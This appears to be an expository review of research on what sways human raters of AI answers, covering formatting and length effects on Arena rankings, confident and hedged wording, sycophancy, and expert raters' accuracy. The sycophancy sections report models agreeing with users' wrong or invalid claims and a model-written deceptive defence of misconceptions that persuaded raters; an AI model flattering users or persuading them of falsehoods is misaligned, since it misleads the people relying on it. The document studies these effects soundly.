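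The table shows how much the odds of winning change when each cue increases by one standard deviation. All estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers.

| Cue | Entered alone | With the other formatting cues | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
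| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These effects are small for a single vote. An 8.3% increase in the odds turns a 50% chance into 52%, and a 16.8% increase turns it into 54%. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to a regression that already included the models and the formatting, the share of votes it classified correctly rose only from 63.5% to 64.2%.

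The ranking changed much more, because a model's writing habits affect every vote it takes part in. Suppose a model always uses two standard deviations more bold text than its opponents. If each standard deviation raises its odds of winning by 19%, its odds would be 1.42 times as high, and it would win 59% of its votes against otherwise equal models. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell by 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose by 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control, and when Zilinskas and colleagues switched it on in July 2026, GPT-5.3 went from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

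The French figure for length probably understates how much more often long answers win. French voters' odds of choosing an answer were 8.3% higher per standard deviation of length, against 28% for Arena's voters, but the two analyses measured length differently. The French analysis used the raw difference in tokens, and extra tokens count for less once answers are long. One standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. Arena used the relative difference, which allows for this levelling-off. The French regression also included several measures that overlap with length, such as the plain ratio of different words to all words, which falls as answers get longer. Answers with a low ratio won more often, so that measure probably absorbed part of the association with length.

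### Why the estimates shrink

The estimates shrink because the cues are correlated, so a cue that enters the regression alone picks up weight that belongs to the others. Suppose that bold text has a true weight of 0.10 and length a true weight of 0.15, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. These numbers are invented. If the regression includes only bold text, its weight will come out at roughly:

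0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175

That is a 19% increase in odds instead of 11%. The voters are the same in both calculations. Compar:IA's estimate for bold text fell similarly, from 20.4% to 11.0% on the same votes, when Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language to the calculation.

Even the 11% can't be attributed to bold text alone, because unmeasured cues, such as how well an answer is organised, may contribute to it. The 11% may also leave out part of bold text's effect. If long answers win partly because bold text makes them easy to scan, an analysis that holds length constant can miss some of that benefit.

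Including the models' scores in the analysis also shrinks the estimates. Without the scores, bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning a vote, vocabulary variety with 32.3% and longer sentences with 23.7%. Including them lowered these figures to 11.0%, 16.8% and 2.3%. Long sentences were therefore mostly a habit of models that people liked for other reasons. The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety were the most robust across different versions of the analysis, although varied vocabulary may partly reflect an answer's use of precise technical terms.

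Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote after one turn of conversation, but only 3.1% higher odds after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that emphasis helps voters most when they have seen little of either model. That is plausible, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in their questions or their patience.

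### Weaker evidence for a taste for length

Not every dataset has a large length gap between chosen and rejected answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 169,000 pairs of answers in which a person chose the more helpful or less harmful one. The chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of fewer than three words. Positive sentiment and polite wording had almost no correlation with which answer was chosen.

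That gap is tiny, but it may not contradict the arena results. An average gap depends on how much the answers differ in length as well as how much raters like length, and most of these pairs were close in length. If the two answers in every pair differed by 30 words, the longer one would have to win 55% of the time to produce an average gap of 2.87 words. That is close to the 56% that LMSYS's coefficient implies for one standard deviation. The collection also includes requests for harmful help, where a fuller answer may deserve to lose. Oprea and Bâra's result shows that raters did not put length above everything else, but they may still have had some preference for it.

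An experiment in *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) comes closer to separating length from content. The researchers took short descriptions of photographs, such as one of three girls playing a video game, and had GPT-4o-mini write two longer versions of each. The padded version added words but no information, as in "a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity". The richer version combined five people's descriptions of the same photograph, and added that the girls were young, sat side by side and were using a Nintendo Wii.

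Thirty people each chose between two descriptions for each of 30 photographs. When a padded version and a more informative one were equally long, they clearly preferred the more informative one. They also preferred it to the short original after a statistical adjustment for length. So people can tell information from padding and do not simply favor longer text.

This was easier for participants than it is for a visitor to Arena. They could see the photograph, so they could check what each description added. The instructions also warned them that a long description might contain less information than a short one and asked them to take that into account. Kapur and colleagues included the warning because earlier research had found that raters use length as a shortcut. Their result shows what people can do when warned about the problem, but not how often they do it unprompted.

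The same project also found that whether length is a reliable sign of detail depends on who wrote the text. Kapur and colleagues used a program to measure specificity, meaning how well a description identifies its own photograph among 5,000. Longer descriptions were more specific when people wrote them, but not when GPT-4o-mini did. When the researchers asked the model to be concise, its descriptions became both shorter and more specific. A reader who has learned from human writing that more words mean more detail could therefore be misled by text from a language model.

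### Is length a bias or a signal of quality?

In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded that voters in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and that Arena had begun to correct for this. An answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality, so the correction removes only error.

A longer answer may be more complete. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. In that case, adjusting for length would take away some of the credit the model earned. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affected language model judges' ratings through the amount of information in an answer. People might well prefer longer answers for the same reason.

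Formatting can also make an answer better. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. Their own data suggest that voters' preference for markup depends on the task. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning the vote in requests for code but 6% lower odds in writing tasks. Tasks were sorted only roughly, by keyword, but the pattern is what one would expect if people like formatting that suits the task.

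There is also a reasonable case for setting presentation aside when comparing what models know, because a user can ask a model for a shorter answer or no bullet points but can't ask it to know more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), from which LMSYS adapted its method, frames the question as which answer people would prefer if both were the same length. It applied the adjustment to an automatic judge, and the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The judge had apparently given length more weight than people did.

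In that case the human votes served as the standard. Zilinskas and colleagues tested the votes themselves against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. If voters' taste for presentation were purely a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree with benchmark scores better than the raw ranking does. They measured this agreement with Spearman correlations, which show how similarly two lists order the same models.

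| Benchmark | What it covers | Models | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | Mixed, regularly renewed tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
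| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Agreement fell slightly on all seven benchmarks after the adjustment for formatting, and on six of the seven after the full adjustment. None of these changes was statistically significant. Many of the same models also appear in several of the seven results, so the results aren't independent, and a decline in all seven is weaker evidence than it seems.

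This is weak evidence that the adjustment removes some quality along with any bias, and it doesn't support the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better. But the test could have missed an improvement. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the public leaderboard, had no match in the Epoch index. Advanced mathematics is also a poor standard for judging votes on cover letters or recipes. And capable models may format heavily just because their developers trained them to, in which case formatting would correlate with capability across models without making any particular answer better. Heavy formatters rank higher in the raw French votes, with a correlation of 0.60, which fits either explanation. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish both raw and adjusted rankings, which, given these results, is better than presenting either as the true one.

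Part of the dispute is over what makes an answer good. In July 2026, Arena published an audit of more than two million claims from its users' conversations. In ordinary text conversations, answers made about five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. Suppose one answer makes five claims and another makes ten, each claim has an 87% chance of being true, and errors occur independently.

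| | Five claims | Ten claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true claims | 4.35 | 8.7 |
| Expected share of true claims | 87% | 87% |
| Chance that every claim is true | 50% | 25% |

The longer answer contains twice as much correct information and is equally accurate per claim, but it is half as likely to be free of errors. Length would therefore have positive, zero or negative validity, depending on which of these qualities the rating is meant to capture. Someone who wants an overview may be right to favour the longer answer, while someone who will act on every line, such as a nurse preparing an infusion, may be right to favour the shorter one.

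A vote for a longer answer is harder to defend when the extra length brings errors that should have mattered to the voter. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that those with factual errors received higher ratings than those that were too short. Arena found only a weak positive relation on its platform between how much people like a model and how factual it is. Arena does not consider a preference for style a mistake in itself, but it worries that good presentation hides errors. It now offers an optional ranking that weights the measured accuracy of claims at 25% and votes at 75%.

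The most accurate answer may also be the least useful, which is why accuracy does not carry more weight in human votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* compares an informative answer that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true, and argues that people would prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high.

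## Do confident or agreeable answers get better ratings?

Raters may also judge an answer by how sure it sounds, or by whether it agrees with what they already think. Both cues are more plausible evidence of truth than bullet points are. People who know a subject tend to sound surer than people who are guessing, and an answer that contradicts something the reader rightly believes is wrong. Relying on these cues makes sense if a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, and if the people it agrees with are usually right.

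Most of the experiments on confidence date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Their findings about people probably still hold, but those about how well the cues indicate answer quality may not, because newer models may word their answers differently.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) collected judgments of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance, false statements and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then regressed the scores on the errors, using a method that shrinks small weights to zero.

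Refusals lowered the scores most. False statements and misrepresenting information from the request also lowered them, but had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but they occurred in less than 1% of the texts, too rarely for the regression to measure their effect well.

The small weight on false statements doesn't necessarily mean that raters tolerate them. The regression counted only the errors that crowdworkers noticed, and a false claim that nobody noticed could not lower the score. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Regressions usually give too little weight to badly measured cues, so measurement error may explain part of the gap between refusals and falsehoods. Either way, a single overall score is a poor measure of whether a text is true.

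Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a text false. A bad first impression apparently affected their other ratings.

### Sounding sure

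In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about style. In some, they asked for assertive answers, written as if the model knew the subject well, and in others for cautious and uncertain ones. In two more, they asked for complex or simple language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 answers for each kind of error to estimate the true rates.

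The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every style, but missed more in assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language, but the crowdworkers' error counts hardly varied with complexity, so they did not use a cue that would have helped them.

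These results depend on error counts made by the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for. The instructions also changed more than the tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, a model told to be cautious said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater would have reason to give that answer a low score whatever its tone. Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of quality, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may come across as more assertive.

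Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, kept a model's answer the same and changed only the explanation. Participants saw a question with the answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The nine styles of explanation combined three levels of certainty with three lengths. Each explanation began by saying that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was either long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or just the statement of certainty (about nine words). The 179 participants judged 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o.

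People's estimates of the chance that an answer was right rose with each step up in expressed certainty. They also rose with each step up in length, even though the answer was the same. To test whether the extra text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement of certainty, which had roughly a tenth as many words. The data favoured there being no real difference between the two scores.

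In lens model terms, this is utilisation without validity. For expressed certainty, however, the researchers removed the validity themselves by showing each question about equally often in all nine styles, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to come with "I am sure". The experiment therefore shows that confident wording influences people, but not that they would be wrong to rely on it elsewhere.

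An earlier experiment in the same paper is closer to ordinary conditions because it used the explanations that the models wrote by default. People scored 0.59 to 0.60 on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be right, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

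Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched these internal probabilities. They kept only the judgments in which it did, for instance where the probability was low and the explanation expressed uncertainty. In the remaining data, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the default explanations. This was a simulation, since every participant had seen a mixture of matching and mismatched wording. People who always saw matching wording might learn to trust it more.

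### What people make of a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this kind of learning with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI system's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the capital up later. They relied on nearly 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of those that began with an expression of doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of answers that began plainly, with words such as "The answer is", so an answer didn't have to express certainty for people to rely on it.

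In the second version, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. For one group the wording was always accurate, so confident answers were right and doubtful ones wrong. After about 20 rounds, this group relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones. This shows that people can use accurate wording, although the figures somewhat overstate how well they would usually do, because a perfect cue is easy to learn and the researchers had dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

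For another group, five of the confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. These people relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but someone who had only the wording to go on would have scored best, on average, by relying on every confident answer. Under the rules of the game, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, and looking it up earned nothing.

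The later rounds are more worrying. After the wording became accurate, this group made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had started with right answers in doubtful wording. People seem to have recovered more slowly from an overconfident system than from an underconfident one, although each group had only 25 members.

Answers that hedge also get lower ratings, though a rating is not the same as reliance. Zhou and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four public preference datasets, one of them labelled synthetic. Doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore disliked hedges but didn't favour emphatic certainty, which makes sense if a plain statement already sounds certain. These differences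 are small, and the comparison didn't adjust for quality, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Arena's tone adjustments don't settle the question, because they measure how positive an answer sounds, not how sure.

### The same hedge in another language

People read hedges differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran a similar game with 45 bilingual people for each pair of languages. Each person decided whether to rely on an AI system for 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. Separately, they had models answer thousands of exam questions in each language and counted how many of the strongly worded answers were wrong.

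| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Speakers of Japanese and English relied more on answers in Japanese than on answers in English, whether the answers were worded strongly, moderately or weakly. Speakers of Japanese hedge routinely, so it's reasonable to discount a hedge in Japanese as weaker evidence of doubt. A developer who pools ratings across languages and estimates one weight for hedging would miss this difference.

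Rathi and colleagues multiply reliance by the error rate to estimate how often people would trust a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimates are 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for the much smaller Llama model. The calculation assumes that people are as likely to trust a wrong answer as a right one, and it combines reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions. It also leaves out the benefit of trusting right answers. About 85% of GPT-4o's strongly worded Japanese answers were right, so it wasn't reckless for people to rely on 79% of such answers. Relying on the Llama model's answers as often would have misled them most of the time, and raters can't tell from the wording alone which of these models wrote an answer.

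### When is confidence a valid cue?

If 85% of a model's confident answers are right and 85% of its hesitant ones are too, confidence doesn't help a rater choose between two answers. GPT-4o came fairly close to this in tests by Rathi and colleagues, where its strongly worded answers were only slightly more accurate than the others. The two Llama 3.1 models showed no significant difference in accuracy.

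Confidence was a better cue to correctness in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023, mostly with prompts that asked the models to express their certainty. On average, 20% of the responses expressed certainty, and 53% of these were right. Another 14% expressed doubt, and 32% of these were right. These figures amount to a correlation of about 0.2 between wording and correctness among the two kinds of response.

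The wording's correlation with people's reliance was far stronger than its validity of 0.2. If equal numbers of answers sound sure and unsure, and people rely on 90% of the sure ones and 10% of the unsure ones, the correlation between wording and reliance is 0.8. But even a weak cue was worth following in the first game, because participants had to decide yes or no and had almost nothing except the wording to go on.

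Confident wording is weak evidence that an answer is correct, partly because it doesn't closely match the model's own certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements that the website PolitiFact had fact-checked. They asked the model how uncertain it was and adjusted those estimates to fit its actual accuracy on other statements. They then measured how assertive its explanations sounded, using a second model trained on human ratings. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3.

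The link between assertiveness and correctness is probably even weaker. Suppose the model's certainty has a 0.4 correlation with being right, and its wording is related to being right only through that certainty. The correlation between assertiveness and correctness would then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 467 Americans to rate how assertive such explanations sounded. These ratings correlated less strongly with the model's certainty, at about 0.15. But the survey included versions that the researchers had made more or less assertive, which would weaken the correlation regardless of how the model normally behaves. The figure of 0.3 is therefore the better guide to ordinary answers, though it comes from one model and one kind of question.

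Showing people more signs of uncertainty doesn't necessarily help them judge an AI's advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some people saw a warning to check the advice, and others saw highlights on the words the model was least sure of. These measures made people follow bad advice less often, but mostly because they followed all advice less often. Only the warning improved people's ability to tell when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions.

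### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot can also please people by telling them they are right, which researchers call sycophancy when those people are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices between AI answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more concise, more authoritative and closer to the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen.

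The regression correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a large reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, roughly the effect of one standard deviation of length in Arena's votes.

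The regression can't show that people preferred agreement to truth. When a user is right, an answer that agrees with them is also true, so if GPT-4 misjudged the truthfulness of some answers, the regression could have attributed part of truth's effect on people's preferences to agreement.

Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the choice directly. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "climate change is a hoax" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, a language model wrote a paragraph that refuted it and another that defended it. The defence was the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Without looking anything up, five crowdworkers then chose the better reply to a user who believed the misconception.

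The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The paper gives exact percentages for how often a preference model, rather than a person, chose the false reply. The highest was 95%, when the other reply only corrected the misconception.

This experiment probably didn't measure a preference for agreement, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs that the false replies supported. They had to resist a skilful argument for a false claim, written by a model instructed to deceive. That is harder than rating ordinary answers, which aren't written to mislead. But the task was easier in one respect, because the crowdworkers weren't being corrected themselves, which people rating replies to their own messages may dislike. The experiment does show that people without the relevant knowledge can be persuaded to prefer a false answer.

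### When the user is right

To separate agreement from truth, a researcher has to know whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets, the last a newer collection of ratings from five countries. A language model identified the claims in users' messages, judged whether they were valid, and scored how far each answer agreed with them. Its results matched human labels in about 92% of cases.

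In HH-RLHF, raters chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The table shows this gap for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
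| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is justified, because when a user states a fact correctly, an answer that confirms it is usually better than one that disputes it. The preference for agreement is among the larger ones when the user's fact is valid. This weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it from them. The preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also found, may largely reflect cases where the user was right.

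Some of the preference for agreement is harder to justify. Where the facts were contested, agreeing with the user was not clearly better than disagreeing, yet people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena still leaned towards the answer that agreed. The largest gap in the table is for Chatbot Arena users who made invalid claims about morals or relationships, for example to defend something they shouldn't have done. Voters still favoured answers that agreed with these claims, even though agreement was a sign of a worse answer.

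One possible reason is that Arena's voters are judging replies to their own messages. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only played the part of a user, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. But the collections also differ in their questions and models, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. Some of the groups may also be small. The researchers say only that each group had at least 100 cases, and with 100 cases a gap could be off by about 14 points in either direction. Arena's gap of 23.4 would still be clearly above zero, but the gaps of 3.4 and −2.3 for the same kind of claim in the other two collections could be due to chance.

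The preference for agreement also varies with how much is at stake for the user, but in opposite directions in the two datasets. Among Arena's voters, the gap was 16.3 points when more was at stake and 7.8 when less was. In HH-RLHF, it was 2.9 points when more was at stake and 12.5 when less was. None of these figures adjust for length or for which model wrote the answer.

How much a rater can learn from a model's agreement depends on the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, about 3,300 messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. The rate at which they did so ranged from 0.18% to 48% across models. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate by an average of seven percentage points.

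Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of a user's claims are correct and that a model agrees with every correct claim. If the model also agrees with 1% of the wrong claims, a claim it agrees with has an over 99% chance of being correct. If it agrees with half of the wrong claims, the chance is 82%. If it agrees with all of them, the chance is 70%, the same as before the user asked.

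## How well can raters tell right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers who know in advance which answers are better can measure how accurately raters judge them. They can have a model write better and worse answers on purpose, plant errors, or use computer code, which they can test. In these studies, people usually do better than chance, but often not by much.

### How lawyers judged answers of known quality

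For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising US lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. The tasks included drafting counter-arguments to a brief and finding the contract provisions that a change of control would trigger.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. For each task, the researchers told it to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They treated these levels as the true quality ranking after a lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. They generated 50 versions at each level so that no result would depend on one unusually good or bad answer.

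For some tasks, a lawyer chose between each pair of answers. For others, the lawyer scored each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

| | Choosing between two answers | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Correlation of the pooled ranking with the intended order | 0.91 | 0.15 |
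| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row. The 66.9% figure may understate the lawyers' accuracy, because the instructions didn't guarantee that every "excellent" answer was better than every "good" one. When GPT-5.4 compared pairs from neighbouring levels, it picked the higher level only 67% to 69% of the time. A lawyer who chose a "good" answer that really was better counts as wrong.

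Pooling removes errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer, so the pooled ranking is much closer to the intended order than individual choices are. On average, 17 lawyers compared the same two levels for each task. If each had a 66.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. But pooling doesn't remove an error that most lawyers share, such as a liking for a misleading cue.

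On about three quarters of the rubrics' criteria, answers from different levels received the same number of points. The rubrics may not have covered the qualities that the researchers had varied, in which case better rubrics could have done better. Their poor result therefore doesn't show that lawyers are bad at scoring. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing between two answers may be quicker partly because people take shortcuts, such as favouring the longer one.

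### When the longer answer was the worse one

The longer answer was the higher-level one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a rater who looked only at word count would have beaten the lawyers by 32 percentage points. The lawyers gave length less weight than it deserved in this set of answers, but they couldn't have known that. Length was a reliable cue because of how the answers were made, since a model told to be deep and complete writes more.

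The lawyers did seem to use length, though. In a follow-up, 12 of them judged 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the length difference reversed. The researchers kept each excellent answer and had the same model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,500, the new version had about 2,500. The excellent answers won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it.

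To estimate how much of the lawyers' original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them. Write *L* for the part of the advantage that goes with length and *Q* for the rest, both in percentage points:

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

This gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and the share unrelated to length could be from 6% to 57%.

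Yang and colleagues don't call the length-related part a bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and generating a new version to fit a word count may change its quality in other ways. For example, an intermediate answer that grows by 1,000 words may cover issues the old version left out and actually be better than the excellent one.

The lawyers' choices also didn't become steadily more reliable as the difference in length grew. In the original comparisons, they picked the higher-level answer 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest length gaps, 71% in the third quarter and 66% in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded to which answer was longer, not how much longer.

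### Missing an error or not minding it

A rater who prefers an answer with an error may have missed the error, or may have noticed it but cared more about something else. A single overall vote can't show which happened. One way to find out is to ask raters about accuracy separately, as Wu and Aji did in *Style Over Substance* (2023).

For the study, GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions contained factual errors, some contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and each came in a long form of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

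The answers were compared by 377 crowdworkers. Twenty "experts" also judged a sample of 200 comparisons, but they needed a master's degree from an English-speaking country and didn't have to know the subjects. Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings implies a probability of winning. The table converts their ratings into these probabilities.

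| Comparison | Crowdworkers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Long, correct but ungrammatical answer beats long answer with major errors | 49% | 78% |
| Short correct answer beats short answer with major errors | 55% | 76% |
| The same two short answers, judged on accuracy alone | 51% | 81% |

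The crowdworkers preferred a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one, but the better-educated group did not. That group's ratings are imprecise because some types of answer appeared in only 28 of its comparisons.

The crowdworkers probably did so badly because most of them missed the errors. As the last row shows, they rated the two short answers as almost equally accurate. If they had noticed the errors but cared more about length, they would have given the flawed answers low marks for accuracy. Some may not have read the answers at all, since the crowdworkers' ratings were all close together, as they would be if many people had clicked at random. GPT-4, which also acted as a judge, sometimes pointed out major errors in its written explanation and still preferred the flawed answer to a short correct one.

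Raters in the 2025 study with planted errors did better than these crowdworkers and were right about 77% of the time, excluding ties. But people still miss many errors even when they only have to judge correctness.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. They judged whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a function has returned the right result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. The average of the two figures, about 61%, is a fairer measure than either alone, because someone who accepted every assertion would score 100% on the correct ones and 0% on the incorrect ones. The programmers' confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were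 right or wrong.

The gap was widest for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed when one list contained the same element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

Missed errors can also end up in the data that researchers use as a standard. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers rechecked 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled factually consistent. A language model suggested possible errors, which the researchers confirmed or rejected, and they found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries.

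Raters also mark errors that aren't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 errors that crowdworkers had marked in generated text and judged only 45% of the marks correct. The rest included false alarms, but also marks that were partly correct or gave the wrong type of error.

### What raters read

Raters can miss an error simply because they didn't read that part of the answer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurry except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly which words people read and for how long.

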